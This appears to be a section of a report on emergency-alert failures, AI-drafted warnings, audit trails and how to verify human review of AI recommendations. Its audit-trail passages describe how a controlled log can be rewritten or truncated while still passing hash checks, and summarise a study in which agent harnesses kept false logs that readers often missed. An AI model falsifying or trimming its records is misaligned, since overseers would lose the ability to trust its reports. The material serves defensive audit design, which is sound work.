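The outline of the target area never reached the part of IPAWS that handles phone alerts, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025). The software gave the operator no warning that the outline was missing. Genasys's chief executive says in Government Technology's *Tech Not at Fault in Fire Alert Failures, Company Says* that the system then defaulted to the whole county. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that it knew of no obvious anomaly visible to operators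 on the screen before the message went out.

The alert's wording made the error worse. It announced an evacuation warning "in your area", according to Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025). If it had named the neighbourhood, a resident of Long Beach, far from the fire, could have seen that it was meant for someone else. This safeguard would have been easy to add, and it doesn't require predicting how the software will fail.

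The county cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message about 20 minutes later, but some phones kept receiving old alerts for days. *As Eaton blaze burned in January, officials were just as confused* (Kofsky, 2025) describes emails and texts, obtained by ABC News, that show county staff trying to work out where the old alerts were coming from. One coordinator assured a colleague, "We didn't send anything out. Promise." The county initially heard that mobile networks were releasing stored messages as their power came back. Garcia's office later rejected the downed-tower explanation and blamed network overload, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers.

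Nobody has independently established why the outline disappeared. Genasys traced the problem to one version of its user interface but couldn't reproduce it. Its chief executive said he didn't know whether the software was at fault. In a later statement, Genasys blamed a network disruption and said, "This wasn't a software failure". Garcia's office calls it a software failure but also reports the company's belief that the network was to blame. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a network can lose data, but software that then sends the alert without its target area and without telling the operator is also faulty.

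The county had hired a consulting firm, the McChrystal Group, to review its response to the fires, and Garcia's report suggested that the firm might examine Genasys's explanation. But the firm's 130-page report doesn't mention the alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One county official said that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires, while the county's information centre said that Garcia's report had already dealt with the matter.

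On 7 January, before the false alert, a county official told Genasys that when staff selected several zones, the alert went to only one of them. The next day the company said it had identified an underlying issue that needed more investigation. These alerts reached too few people, while the false alert reached too many, and no one has shown that the two problems had the same cause. Still, the county could have treated the unexplained targeting errors as a reason to switch to the state's alert system sooner. It switched on 10 January, after the false alert.

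Testing before the fires might not have found the fault. The county had been using the software for about a month and had allowed only a short overlap with its previous system. Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?* reports that the county's emergency director had asked for five months in 2017, and that counties can practise on a test server. An ordinary practice alert would probably have gone to the right place. To expose the kind of fault Genasys describes, a tester would have had to interrupt the connection while the software was sending the message.

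Genasys has since added a prompt that warns the operator when an alert is about to go to the entire county. This is better than Hawaii's prompt because it gives the operator information they may not have. It would have helped on 9 January only if the outline had vanished before the operator pressed send. Genasys also says its software now checks that the targeting data match across all channels before sending an alert, which addresses the problem the company describes more directly.

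Older methods wouldn't necessarily be safer. Before the zone maps, staff drew target areas by hand and moved files between systems, a process the county calls slow and prone to errors. Genasys, the vendor, says its software cut the average time to issue an evacuation alert from 40 to 60 minutes to six. If that is even roughly right, residents gained far more time from the software than they lost to the false alert.

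### The earthquake that never happened

ShakeAlert is the earthquake warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS). On 4 December 2025, at 8:06 a.m., it issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The alert reached phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed epicentre. According to KQED, the system's operations lead called this its first completely false alert, although it had sometimes alerted more people than it should have.

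USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The processing software interpreted data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three stations gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned, a fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city. The software's controls for stopping false alerts from such signals weren't sufficient.

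The five stations were weaker evidence than they seemed, because three of them failed for the same reason. There were only three separate faults, and they happened to coincide.

As with Google's earthquake alerts, people close to a real earthquake couldn't have waited for someone to approve the warning. A delay matters less further away, because strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second and would have taken about a minute and a half to reach the Bay Area. In principle, the system could have alerted nearby phones at once, then checked whether other stations were also detecting an earthquake before alerting distant ones. This check would still be automatic, since a minute is very little time for a person to understand what has happened. The USGS says it is working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers, and it is keeping the requirement for extremely rapid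 alerts.

Reports differ on how long the correction took. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, says the agency cancelled the alert several minutes later. FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* says it took roughly an hour, though the earthquake disappeared from the agency's website within moments. The delay probably did less harm than the one in Hawaii, because people who take cover from an earthquake soon notice that nothing is shaking, while people sheltering from a missile can't tell that it isn't coming.

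The USGS investigated its own system, so this wasn't third-party verification. But within six weeks it had identified a specific fault at each station. No one has explained the Los Angeles case as specifically.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the false earthquake alert as Incident 1303 and links to The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025), but the USGS's explanation doesn't mention AI. Anyone who counts entries in such a database to estimate how often AI fails in emergencies will therefore include some failures of ordinary automation.

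### Maps from a chatbot

The Alabama case clearly concerns generative AI, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026. A county emergency manager used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, and published it, but it was inaccurate. Bittle learned this from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, and Myers had heard about it from a meteorologist.

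A second-hand account can't establish how long the graphic stayed up or whether anyone acted on it. Myers says the motive was to get people to focus on the risk in the county. The chatbot produced what the manager wanted, so the manager had no obvious reason to be suspicious. A meteorologist might have been suspicious straight away, because sting jets are usually associated with winter storms at higher latitudes. A phone call to the local weather office before publication would probably have been enough to catch the error.

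Residents had little chance of spotting the error themselves. Just before landfall, the emergency manager of Mobile County, on the Alabama coast, advised people to get updates from a trusted source like the National Weather Service (Duggins, 2026, *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates*). This was good advice, but most people would also trust a county emergency manager.

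A similar mistake by the National Weather Service is better documented. In January 2026, its office in Missoula posted a wind forecast for part of Idaho on a map that showed two nonexistent towns, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed that a local office had used AI to create the base map. It said it had corrected the map quickly, but according to Mellen, in *'Whata Bod'*, the post went up on a Saturday and came down on Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. Anyone in the office who knew the area could have caught the error by glancing at the place names.

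In a third case, nobody has established whether AI was involved. In May 2026, DeKalb County, Georgia, sent out a map of suspected arsons with misplaced roads and misshapen letters. Two experts told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the errors resembled those of AI but that they couldn't be sure (*Is it AI?*, 2026). The interim fire chief didn't know exactly how the map had been made and thought someone had taken an image from Google. The county's mapping team was not involved, and produced a new map after the newspaper asked questions. A one-line note of who made the original map, and with what tool, would have shown whether AI was used.

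### Where review failed

| Incident | Review before release | Time to correction | Who investigated | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | One officer answered a generic prompt | 13 minutes on social media, 38 through the alert systems | The FCC and the state | A second officer's approval and a prepared correction |
| Los Angeles | The operator chose the right area but couldn't see it disappear | Under 3 minutes to cancel, about 20 to send a corrected message | A congressional office, using answers from the county, the vendor and federal agencies | An automatic check of the area actually transmitted |
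| ShakeAlert | None by a person, because there was no time | Between several minutes and an hour, depending on the report | The USGS | Tests with faulty stations and broken connections |
| Alabama | No effective check that Myers describes | Unknown | No known official inquiry | A meteorologist's check |

A rule that a person must approve every alert would not have prevented the errors in Hawaii or Los Angeles, because a person did approve them. In Hawaii, the approval was a formality because the officer only had to confirm a decision he had already made. The operator in Los Angeles gave a real approval but could not see the fault. In Alabama, the person who wanted the graphic apparently also judged whether it was good enough to publish. A second person would have helped in Hawaii and Alabama but probably not in Los Angeles, where the screen would have shown them the same correct area.

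Agencies can prepare to correct a false alert without predicting what will go wrong, and doing so would have helped in all of these cases. Ontario's government took 108 minutes to correct a false alert about a nuclear power station in 2020, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro. McGinnis recommends that agencies write down a procedure beforehand and send corrections through the same systems as the original alert.

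### The errors that don't become incidents

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often human review works. Whether reviewers stopped 95 of every 100 wrong alerts or only five, the public would hear only about the ones they missed. Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unusually large number of surprise drills, but the FCC's investigation concerns the one in which an officer sent a live alert.

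Fowlkes told Congress in 2018 that US authorities had issued more than 35,000 alerts to mobile phones in five years, so false alerts on the scale of Hawaii's are clearly rare. But to calculate what share of wrong alerts its staff catch before sending, an agency would also need to know how many wrong alerts they had drafted and then stopped.

Incidents are also more likely to become public when they affect many people or look absurd. Journalists noticed "Whata Bod" because the name is ridiculous, but a forecast that puts a band of strong wind 30 miles too far east looks like any other. None of these cases comes from an ambulance dispatch centre, but that is only weak evidence that AI works well there. When software ranks one call too low, the caller may never learn that software was involved, and the family may blame the delay on a busy night.

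Missing alerts are harder to notice than false ones and can be deadlier. During the Eaton Fire, part of Altadena got no evacuation alert until nearly 3:30 a.m., and all 17 deaths known at the time occurred there. Genasys said the technology had been working. ProPublica reports that officials in Kerr County, Texas, sent no IPAWS alerts to warn people of the July 2025 flood. It also reports that some emergency managers have lost their jobs after warning of disasters that did not materialize, which makes others reluctant to send alerts.

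This complicates the lesson from Hawaii, because requiring a second approval makes a false alert less likely but can also delay a real one or give a nervous official another reason to wait. An agency that learns only from false alerts will keep adding approvals. For a missile warning, two trained officers in the same room can agree in seconds. A rural county with one person on duty at night would need a neighbouring county or the state to provide the second approval, and a rule allowing that person to send the alert alone if nobody answers.

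After the Hawaii alert, the FCC asked whether a standard way of reporting false alerts would be worth the burden. Even a complete register of false alerts would leave out those that a colleague stopped before they were sent. Agencies could record these as well, much as airlines collect reports of near misses. Hawaii's agency told the FCC in 2018 that it now required two people to sign off on every test and live alert. It could start by recording each time the second person refused and whether the refusal was right.

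## Audit trails: what they record and what they can show

If Hawaii's emergency management agency logged only that a second officer had refused an alert, nobody could later tell from the log whether the refusal was right. A reader would also need to know what was on the officer's screen, what else the officer knew, and whether the threat was real. Accepted recommendations need the same detail, because they include every software error that reviewers miss.

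### One recommendation, field by field

In this invented example, flood software recommends at 2:10 a.m. that a town evacuate two riverside districts, Zone A and Zone B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident and entry | Incident 118, entry 41 |
| Input data and their age | River gauge: 3.90 m, 10 minutes old. Rain radar: 5 minutes old. Rainfall forecast: 62 mm, 8 hours 10 minutes old |
| Model and version | River model 4.2 with settings file 17, which recommends evacuation at a 50% chance of water entering homes |
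| Output and confidence | Zone A 81%, Zone B 56% |
| Screen display | Both zones in red with the words "Evacuate now"; no percentages or data ages |
| Who saw it, and when | Duty officer 0417, at 2:13 |
| Other information consulted | Bridge camera at 2:15; phone call to the Zone B flood warden at 2:17 |
| Action | At 2:24, approved Zone A and rejected Zone B |
| Reason for the override | "Warden says water in Zone B is 60 cm below top of bank and steady" |
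| Message sent | Alert gateway sent the warning to Zone A at 2:26 |
| Outcome, added two days later | River peaked at 4.60 m at 6:50. Water entered 71 homes in Zone A and none in Zone B |

The officer was right about Zone B, and the software may have been wrong because its rainfall forecast was old. An investigator could test this by rerunning the model with a newer forecast. If the model no longer made the recommendation for Zone B, the agency would know to fix its data feed rather than the model. If the record gave only "62 mm", the investigator couldn't tell that the forecast was old.

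The screen display needs its own entry because it can differ from the output. The software calculated quite different risks for the two zones but showed both in the same red. If the officer had evacuated both, someone reading only the output might have blamed the officer for ignoring a difference that the screen didn't show. The message also needs its own entry because it can differ from the screen. In Los Angeles, the operator's screen showed the correct area, but the alert went out with no area specified.

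The software should also log each assessment that leads to no recommendation, so that reviewers can count the floods it missed. A model that assesses 40 zones every 15 minutes would add 3,840 entries a day, which is very little data to store. If it recommends an evacuation and nobody opens the recommendation, the log should record that too.

### When a language model drafts the warning

Suppose the officer then asks a language model to draft the public warning for Zone A. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a record that links technical details, such as the model version and its settings, to the people who approved its use. For the flood warning, the agency would need to keep:

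- the prompt, meaning both the agency's standing instructions and the officer's request
- the documents that the software retrieved for the model, as they read that night
- the exact model version and its settings, including how much the wording can vary
- the first draft, the officer's edits, the final text and the name of the person who approved it.

The draft might tell residents to go to Northgate School because the software retrieved last year's list of shelters. If the officer notices and changes it to the leisure centre, the published warning will be correct. An agency that keeps only the final text will then not learn that the software used an old list, and the next officer might not notice the error. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes a related problem in which a search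 finds documents that mention shelters but does not reveal that one is full or unsafe after an earthquake.

The agency has to save the draft itself because it may not be able to generate the same text again. The same prompt can produce different wording each time, and a provider may update a model the agency uses over the internet.

Edits can also suggest how people use the drafts. In an invented hospital case, Ojewale and colleagues say that investigators would want to know how often doctors accepted drafted notes with minimal edits. A high share of such notes should prompt a closer look, but it wouldn't prove carelessness, since a good draft needs few changes.

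AI agents need a longer record because they take several steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log each tool the agent uses, what it asked the tool to do, the result, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The reasoning may help an investigator find where a task went wrong, but it is text the model generated and may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

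### Protecting the record

All the systems involved should set their clocks from the same source. If the alert gateway's clock ran three minutes slow, the 2:26 warning would carry the time 2:23 and appear to have gone out before the officer approved it.

The software should be able to add entries to the audit trail but not change or delete them, and staff should correct a mistake by adding a new entry. A different team should keep a second copy somewhere else, so that one flooded server room or one dishonest administrator can't destroy both.

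A hash chain makes changes to an audit trail easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different code. Finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. In a chain, the computer calculates each entry's code from that entry's text and the previous entry's code. Real codes are often 64 characters long, but the invented ones in this example have four.

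| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:10, software recommends evacuating A and B | None | 7F3A |
| 2 | 2:24, officer approves A and rejects B | 7F3A | C19E |
| 3 | 2:26, gateway sends warning to A | C19E | 04B8 |

If someone later changes entry 1 to say that the software recommended evacuating only Zone A, the entry's code will no longer match the 7F3A in entry 2. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a logging program of this kind by tampering with its records in 2,000 randomised trials. The check detected every change, as expected from the mathematics.

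However, someone who controls the whole log can change entry 1 and recalculate all three codes to produce a consistent chain. They can also delete entry 3, and the first two entries will still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a tool for AI assistants that view a shared screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a log with the end cut off, or even an empty one. Ojewale and colleagues write that rechecking the chain would show whether anyone had shortened the log, but the chain alone can't show this.

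The remedy is to give the latest code to someone else. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, recommends storing the code outside the system for this reason. If a neighbouring county had received the code 04B8 at 2:27, it could tell if anyone later rewrote or shortened the log up to that point. Entries added after the code was last sent could still be changed or removed without detection, so an agency should send the latest code every few minutes during an incident.

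### An intact log can still be false

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything that happened.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a log can pass a hash-chain check even when its record is false. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software, then made the program that runs the agent keep a false record. In 14 runs the program left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The log passed the check all 28 times.

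Dai and colleagues also ran one of the most direct tests so far of whether people can reconstruct what an AI system did from its log. Five programs for running agents each attempted 14 coding tasks. Three AI models then read the logs and tried to identify the fault the agent had been working on. They succeeded in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. Five people also read one log for each task, and the majority identified the fault in 11 of the 14.

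The readers were much worse at noticing false logs. The researchers had changed one detail in each of 115 logs, choosing changes that were hard to spot.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Genuine logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| First AI model | 49% | 5% |
| Second AI model | 85% | 42% |
| Third AI model | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

A second log, which the agent's program could not write to, solved most of this problem. It recorded the processes that ran on the computer and the messages between the program and the AI model. In a later set of runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, an automatic comparison of the two logs found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine logs. It also found a fault nobody had planted, in which one widely used program had left some of the model's replies out of its own log in 19 of 28 runs.

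These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the percentages don't apply to flood officers. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with dispatch or evacuation records. But the second log helped because it gave readers something to compare the first with, and that reason applies to any system.

Emergency agencies often already have a second record of events. The alert gateway records what it sent, the phone system records calls, and the river gauge may store its own readings. In the invented evacuation, an auditor could check that the gateway sent the Zone A warning after the officer approved it, and that the phone system recorded a call to the warden at 2:17.

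Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains how to turn a general promise into a claim an auditor can check. An agency might say that an officer approves every evacuation warning. To make this checkable, the agency would have to specify the approval policy, the period, the records needed, who writes them, and a rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The rule might be that each warning the gateway sent between November and March must match an earlier approval by a logged-in officer for the same zone and wording.

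If the approval log is complete, one warning without an approval would disprove the claim that an officer approved every warning. Confirming the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that no warning bypassed the gateway. If the approval log for one night is lost, Zhao would call the claim undecidable unless another warning disproved it, because a missing entry might mean that the officer never approved the warning or only that the agency lost the record.

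### Keeping records during a disaster

Floods and storms can cut off power and networks when the record matters most. If software confirms that an entry is saved while it is still in temporary memory, a power cut can erase the entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines this problem for AI decisions, measuring the path from when a system confirms an entry to when the entry is recovered after a failure.

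It is probably safest to save each entry on the local machine first and copy it elsewhere when the network allows. An urgent warning shouldn't have to wait for a distant server to confirm receipt of the log entry. Numbering the entries on each machine would reveal any gaps. If the computers fail completely, staff can take notes on paper and enter them later, with both the time of the event and the time of entry.

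A large flood may involve a national forecasting centre, a county and several police forces, each with its own log. A shared incident number would make these logs easier to match. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations exchange signed references to particular entries instead of sharing whole logs. The county's log could then identify the exact forecast the county received, and an investigator could confirm that the national centre had issued the same one. Barr and colleagues want vendors to show which jurisdictions' information went into each AI response.

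Under the Singapore Consensus, whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents is responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent. Agencies responding to a flood may have no such shared software, so they would need to agree beforehand on who will assemble the combined record.

Emergency records contain sensitive information, such as a caller's address or illness. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts this content and later makes it unrecoverable, but keeps the entry, the decision and a hash of the content, so the chain still passes its check. A hash is weak protection for something as short as a phone number, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match, unless the agency combines the number with a secret key first.

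Erasing content also limits what an investigator can learn. Without the recording of a call, an investigator can still see from the log that the dispatcher rejected a recommendation, but not whether the caller gave a good reason to reject it. This is another reason to keep recordings longer than the legal minimum.

The flood software's log also has to fit with the notes responders already keep. In the United States, they use an activity log, form ICS 214, to record notable events during an incident. The form might contain the warden's exact words or an order given by radio, neither of which the software would have. Using the same incident number and clock in both records would let a reader put the events in order.

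After an incident, many agencies hold an after-action review, in which staff discuss what they expected, what happened and why. By then everyone knows that Zone B stayed dry, and they can easily believe that this was obvious at 2:24. A log of what the officer could see at the time helps correct for hindsight. The review should also cover recommendations that the officer accepted without question, which people are less likely to remember.

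### Calculating how well reviewers do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between detecting a system's errors and relying on it appropriately, which also means leaving its correct outputs alone. The catch rate measures error detection, and judging reliance requires the wrongful override rate as well. An agency can calculate both from a log that includes outcomes. The following invented log covers 100 decisions on whether to evacuate a zone.

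| Software recommended | Officer decided | Homes flooded | Homes stayed dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | Evacuate | 9 | 4 |
| Evacuate | Stay | 1 | 3 |
| Stay | Stay | 2 | 76 |
| Stay | Evacuate | 1 | 4 |

The software was wrong ten times. It recommended seven evacuations of zones that stayed dry (4 + 3) and missed three floods (2 + 1). Officers corrected three of the needless recommendations and one of the missed floods, so their catch rate was 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

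The software was right the other 90 times. Officers cancelled one evacuation that was needed and ordered four that weren't, so their wrongful override rate was 5 ÷ 90, or about 5.6%. Overall, they removed four errors and added five. Missed floods stayed at three, and needless evacuations rose from seven to eight.

Ten software errors are too few to conclude that the officers should stop reviewing, because the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 17% to 69%. Several towns could combine their logs to get a more precise estimate, but only if they used similar software and the same definition of an error. An agency should also calculate the rates separately for each software version, because an update can change which mistakes the software makes.

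A 56% chance of flooding means that the homes should stay dry 44 times in 100, so one dry night doesn't show that the model was faulty. The table counts errors in the recommendation to evacuate, not in the probability. To check the probability, the agency would have to test the model's calibration over many forecasts.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

These calculations depend on knowing what happened, and often nobody does. If an agency records only "no casualties" after a town evacuates, it can't tell whether the evacuation saved lives or was unnecessary.

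There is a partial solution for floods, because moving people doesn't stop the water. Staff can still record the river's peak and check which homes flooded. Checking is harder when the response changes the hazard itself, as when crews put out a small fire early or workers raise a flood barrier. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can estimate it with a model, but the estimate will depend on their assumptions.

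Other outcomes are missing because of the decision under review. When an ambulance goes to a patient, the crew measures vital signs that later show how ill the patient was. If the dispatcher sends no ambulance, there may be no measurements, so the agency knows least about the patients it may have wrongly turned away. It could phone a random sample of the patients who got no ambulance the next day, or match calls to hospital and death records.

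A few missing outcomes can change the results a lot. In the invented log, officers rejected three evacuations of zones recorded as having stayed dry. Suppose nobody had checked, and water had entered homes in all three zones. The software would then have been wrong only seven times, and officers would have caught one of those errors. The catch rate would fall from 40% to 14%, and the wrongful override rate would rise to 8.6%. An agency should therefore enter "unknown" when it doesn't know an outcome, and publish the range of possible results.

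An agency can shadow-run a system before putting it into use. Officers decide as usual while the software stores recommendations they can't see. The agency can then compare both with what happened to see how often the officers and the software miss the same floods. Shadow running can't measure a catch rate, because nobody reviews the software's output. It also can't show an outcome that the officers' decision prevented.

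Once the system is in use, the agency can hide the system's recommendation from officers in a random share of cases, as the Copenhagen and Swedish trials did. Suppose that when the software wrongly recommends staying, officers evacuate in 60% of cases if they can't see the recommendation and in 35% if they can. The 25-percentage-point difference is probably the effect of the bad advice, which a catch rate alone wouldn't show.

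Hiding a flood warning that is probably right would be hard to justify. An agency could instead ask officers to record their own decision before seeing the recommendation, which would give it an unaided judgement for every case. This adds a step, but a flood officer with an hour to decide usually has time for it. A call-taker often doesn't, so hiding recommendations at random may suit dispatch better, particularly while a tool is still unproven.

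### Standards under development

Two standards should eventually give developers more detail on logging than the EU AI Act does. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logs, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the law. Developers who follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

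Neither was final in September 2026. According to Zhao, the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was under approval.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft required logging during normal operation, when automatic monitoring runs a check, and when a person intervenes. Entries had to include times, error details (such as severity and how the system tried to recover) and, where privacy allows, user identities. The draft offered a sample data structure but did not require a specific format.

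A log of errors and human interventions would help engineers find out why a program crashed, but it is less clear that it would help an agency measure human review. A flood model that gives a wrong forecast usually produces no error message, because the program has worked as intended. An officer who reads a recommendation and accepts it may not count as having intervened, so the log may leave out accepted recommendations, which an agency needs to calculate a catch rate.

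The European draft may have a similar gap. In the contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the only heading about the people who review results is in the part on remote biometric identification. Other parts cover events that help an agency monitor a system, which could include a dispatcher's decisions. An agency that wants those decisions logged would be wise to ask for this in its contract rather than rely on the standards.

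### Clicks, time and fear of blame

A logged click doesn't prove that the approver was paying attention. The officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert clicked "yes" while believing that a missile was coming. Zhao points out that a logged approval can't show what the approver understood or, if a whole shift shares one log-in, who clicked.

An agency can log what a reviewer does before deciding, as well as the decision itself. The officer in the invented example checked a camera, phoned a warden and took 11 minutes to decide, which is fairly good evidence of attention. Someone who approves 40 recommendations in two seconds each is almost certainly not reading them. But a reviewer can open a camera feed without looking at it, and some people follow wrong advice even after seeing information that contradicts it. The catch rate is better evidence because it measures whether the reviewer's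 attention made any difference. Seeded errors can supply enough cases to estimate it.

Recording also takes time, mostly the dispatcher's. Nakrani's program needs tens of microseconds per event, which no dispatcher would notice, but typing a reason for an override might take 20 seconds. If accepting takes only one click, a busy dispatcher has an incentive to accept. A short list of reasons or a voice note would reduce the difference, and the phone recording may already contain the explanation. Dispatchers could also add the reason after the call, but the log should show when they did, because a reason written after the outcome is known is less reliable.

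The most serious objection is that staff may act defensively. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later turns out to be right. A permanent record with their names on it could make them more reluctant.

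Records can also protect staff, as the Therac-25 investigation did, but only if managers use them fairly. An agency should examine wrong recommendations that staff accepted as closely as correct ones that they rejected. It could also remove names from the records it gives to the team studying error patterns, and restrict when managers can use the log for discipline. It can't promise complete protection, since a court may still demand the record.

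The log may show whether fear of discipline is affecting decisions. If an officer is disciplined for an override and colleagues then override fewer recommendations, both wrong and correct, they are probably protecting themselves.

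## Independent verification by third parties

An agency that calculates from its own log how often staff catch the AI's mistakes has a stake in the result, and so does a vendor that wants its contract renewed. A third party with no stake can check how accurate the model is on local data, how the software behaves in daily operation, how well staff catch its mistakes, and whether the agency's records match other records of the same events.

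A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model was fairly sensitive, but its servers couldn't handle a quarter of the calls. Published research often checks only the model, or doesn't check even that. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026) reviews 198 studies of automated emergency response and lists limited verification of decision algorithms among the field's persistent problems. The models in dispatch research had no external validation.

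Staff are probably the hardest to check. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the reviewer has heard about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Alternatively, the auditor can have reviewers work with the system for a set time and count the errors they detect. The checklist takes little effort, but a dispatcher could satisfy every item and still accept every wrong recommendation. The test requires people who know how to run experiments, and its result may not apply in another control room.

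Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with testing, for example by testing when the checklist gives no clear result. For emergency software, starting with the checklist seems risky because a centre with good paperwork and poor reviewers would pass it, leaving the auditor no reason to test the reviewers.

### A full verification, step by step

Suppose a county wants to buy software that ranks ambulance calls. The verifier starts with external validation, running the model on several thousand old calls that the county supplies and the developer has never seen, then comparing its rankings with hospital records. The developer shouldn't see the outcomes, or it could adjust the model to fit them. The verifier calculates separate results for groups the model may handle badly, such as callers who speak little English. It also compares the model with a simple rule, such as sending the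 first ambulance to whoever isn't breathing normally, because the county doesn't need the software if the rule does as well.

The next step is shadow running on live calls, because tests on old calls can't detect late data feeds or servers that fail on a busy Saturday. The verifier should set the start and end dates beforehand. Otherwise, the vendor can ask to leave out a bad week.

The third step is an exercise in which dispatchers handle recorded or acted calls at normal speed, with the usual noise, and the verifier has deliberately made some of the software's recommendations wrong. The best errors to plant are those the software made in the first two steps, since a verifier who invents errors will tend to invent obvious ones. The verifier also counts how often dispatchers reject correct recommendations, and has some dispatchers handle the same calls without the software.

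A realistic error rate makes the exercise long. If the software is wrong on 5% of calls, an exercise that keeps that rate needs 1,200 calls to include 60 seeded errors. At three minutes a call, that takes 60 hours of dispatchers' time. A higher error rate would shorten the exercise but might make dispatchers more suspicious of the software than usual.

If the results are good enough, the verifier approves the system with stated limits. An approval might cover version 4.2 of the software, for adult medical calls in English and Spanish, for 12 months. It might require dispatchers to rank calls by hand whenever the transcript falls more than ten seconds behind or the centre has twice its usual peak of calls. Before giving approval, the verifier would pick some ambulance journeys from the vehicles' own location records and check that the agency's log contains the decisions that led to them.

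When the vendor changes the model, the approval lapses and the verifier tests again. How much of the testing to repeat is less clear. Langer and colleagues ask whether to retest after software updates or staff changes but don't settle the question. A reasonable minimum after an update is to run the old calls through the new version and examine every ranking that changed. If the screen layout changes, the verifier should run another exercise with dispatchers, even if the model is the same.

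Last, someone investigates when a patient comes to harm or the software fails. The investigator needs the power to obtain the vendor's logs and suspend the approval. The investigator should also be a different body from the one that approved the system, because the approval may have been a mistake.

### Planting errors, as airports do

Airport security has used seeded errors for decades. In a practice known as threat image projection, software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Whether the screener catches or misses the threat, the software then displays a message that it was artificial. This gives screeners the feedback that dispatchers usually lack and lets supervisors track performance over time.

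The method works at airports because missing a planted picture harms nobody. A wildfire camera network could copy it fairly easily by inserting old footage of smoke into a quiet camera view and withdrawing the alert before any crew left the station. An ambulance service couldn't safely plant a wrong ranking in a live call, so it has to use exercises. In both cases the planted material needs to change regularly, or staff will learn to recognise it.

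Planted threat images test only the person at the screen. Undercover testers, who try to carry mock weapons through the whole checkpoint, can get very different results. In 2015 ABC News reported that such testers had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts at US airports. They knew how checkpoints worked, so an ordinary passenger would probably have succeeded less often, but a good score on planted images doesn't guarantee a secure checkpoint. An emergency exercise should likewise follow some cases all the way from the incoming call to the dispatch order.

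### How many tests are enough

Suppose the dispatchers catch all 60 seeded errors. If their true miss rate were 5%, they would have a 4.6% chance of a perfect score (0.95^60). At 10%, the chance would be only about 0.2%. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against a 10% miss rate, but a rate just under 5% remains possible.

The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have exactly a 5% chance. With n tests and a miss rate of m, it is the solution to:

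(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small m the logarithm of 1 − m is close to −m, so the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, or 5% for 60 tests. Lijo's figure of 352 checks without an error comes from the same calculation. The table gives exact values because this approximation overstates the bound when there are only a few tests.

| Tests, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
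|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 60 tests raises the bound to 7.7%, and three misses raise it to 12.4%.

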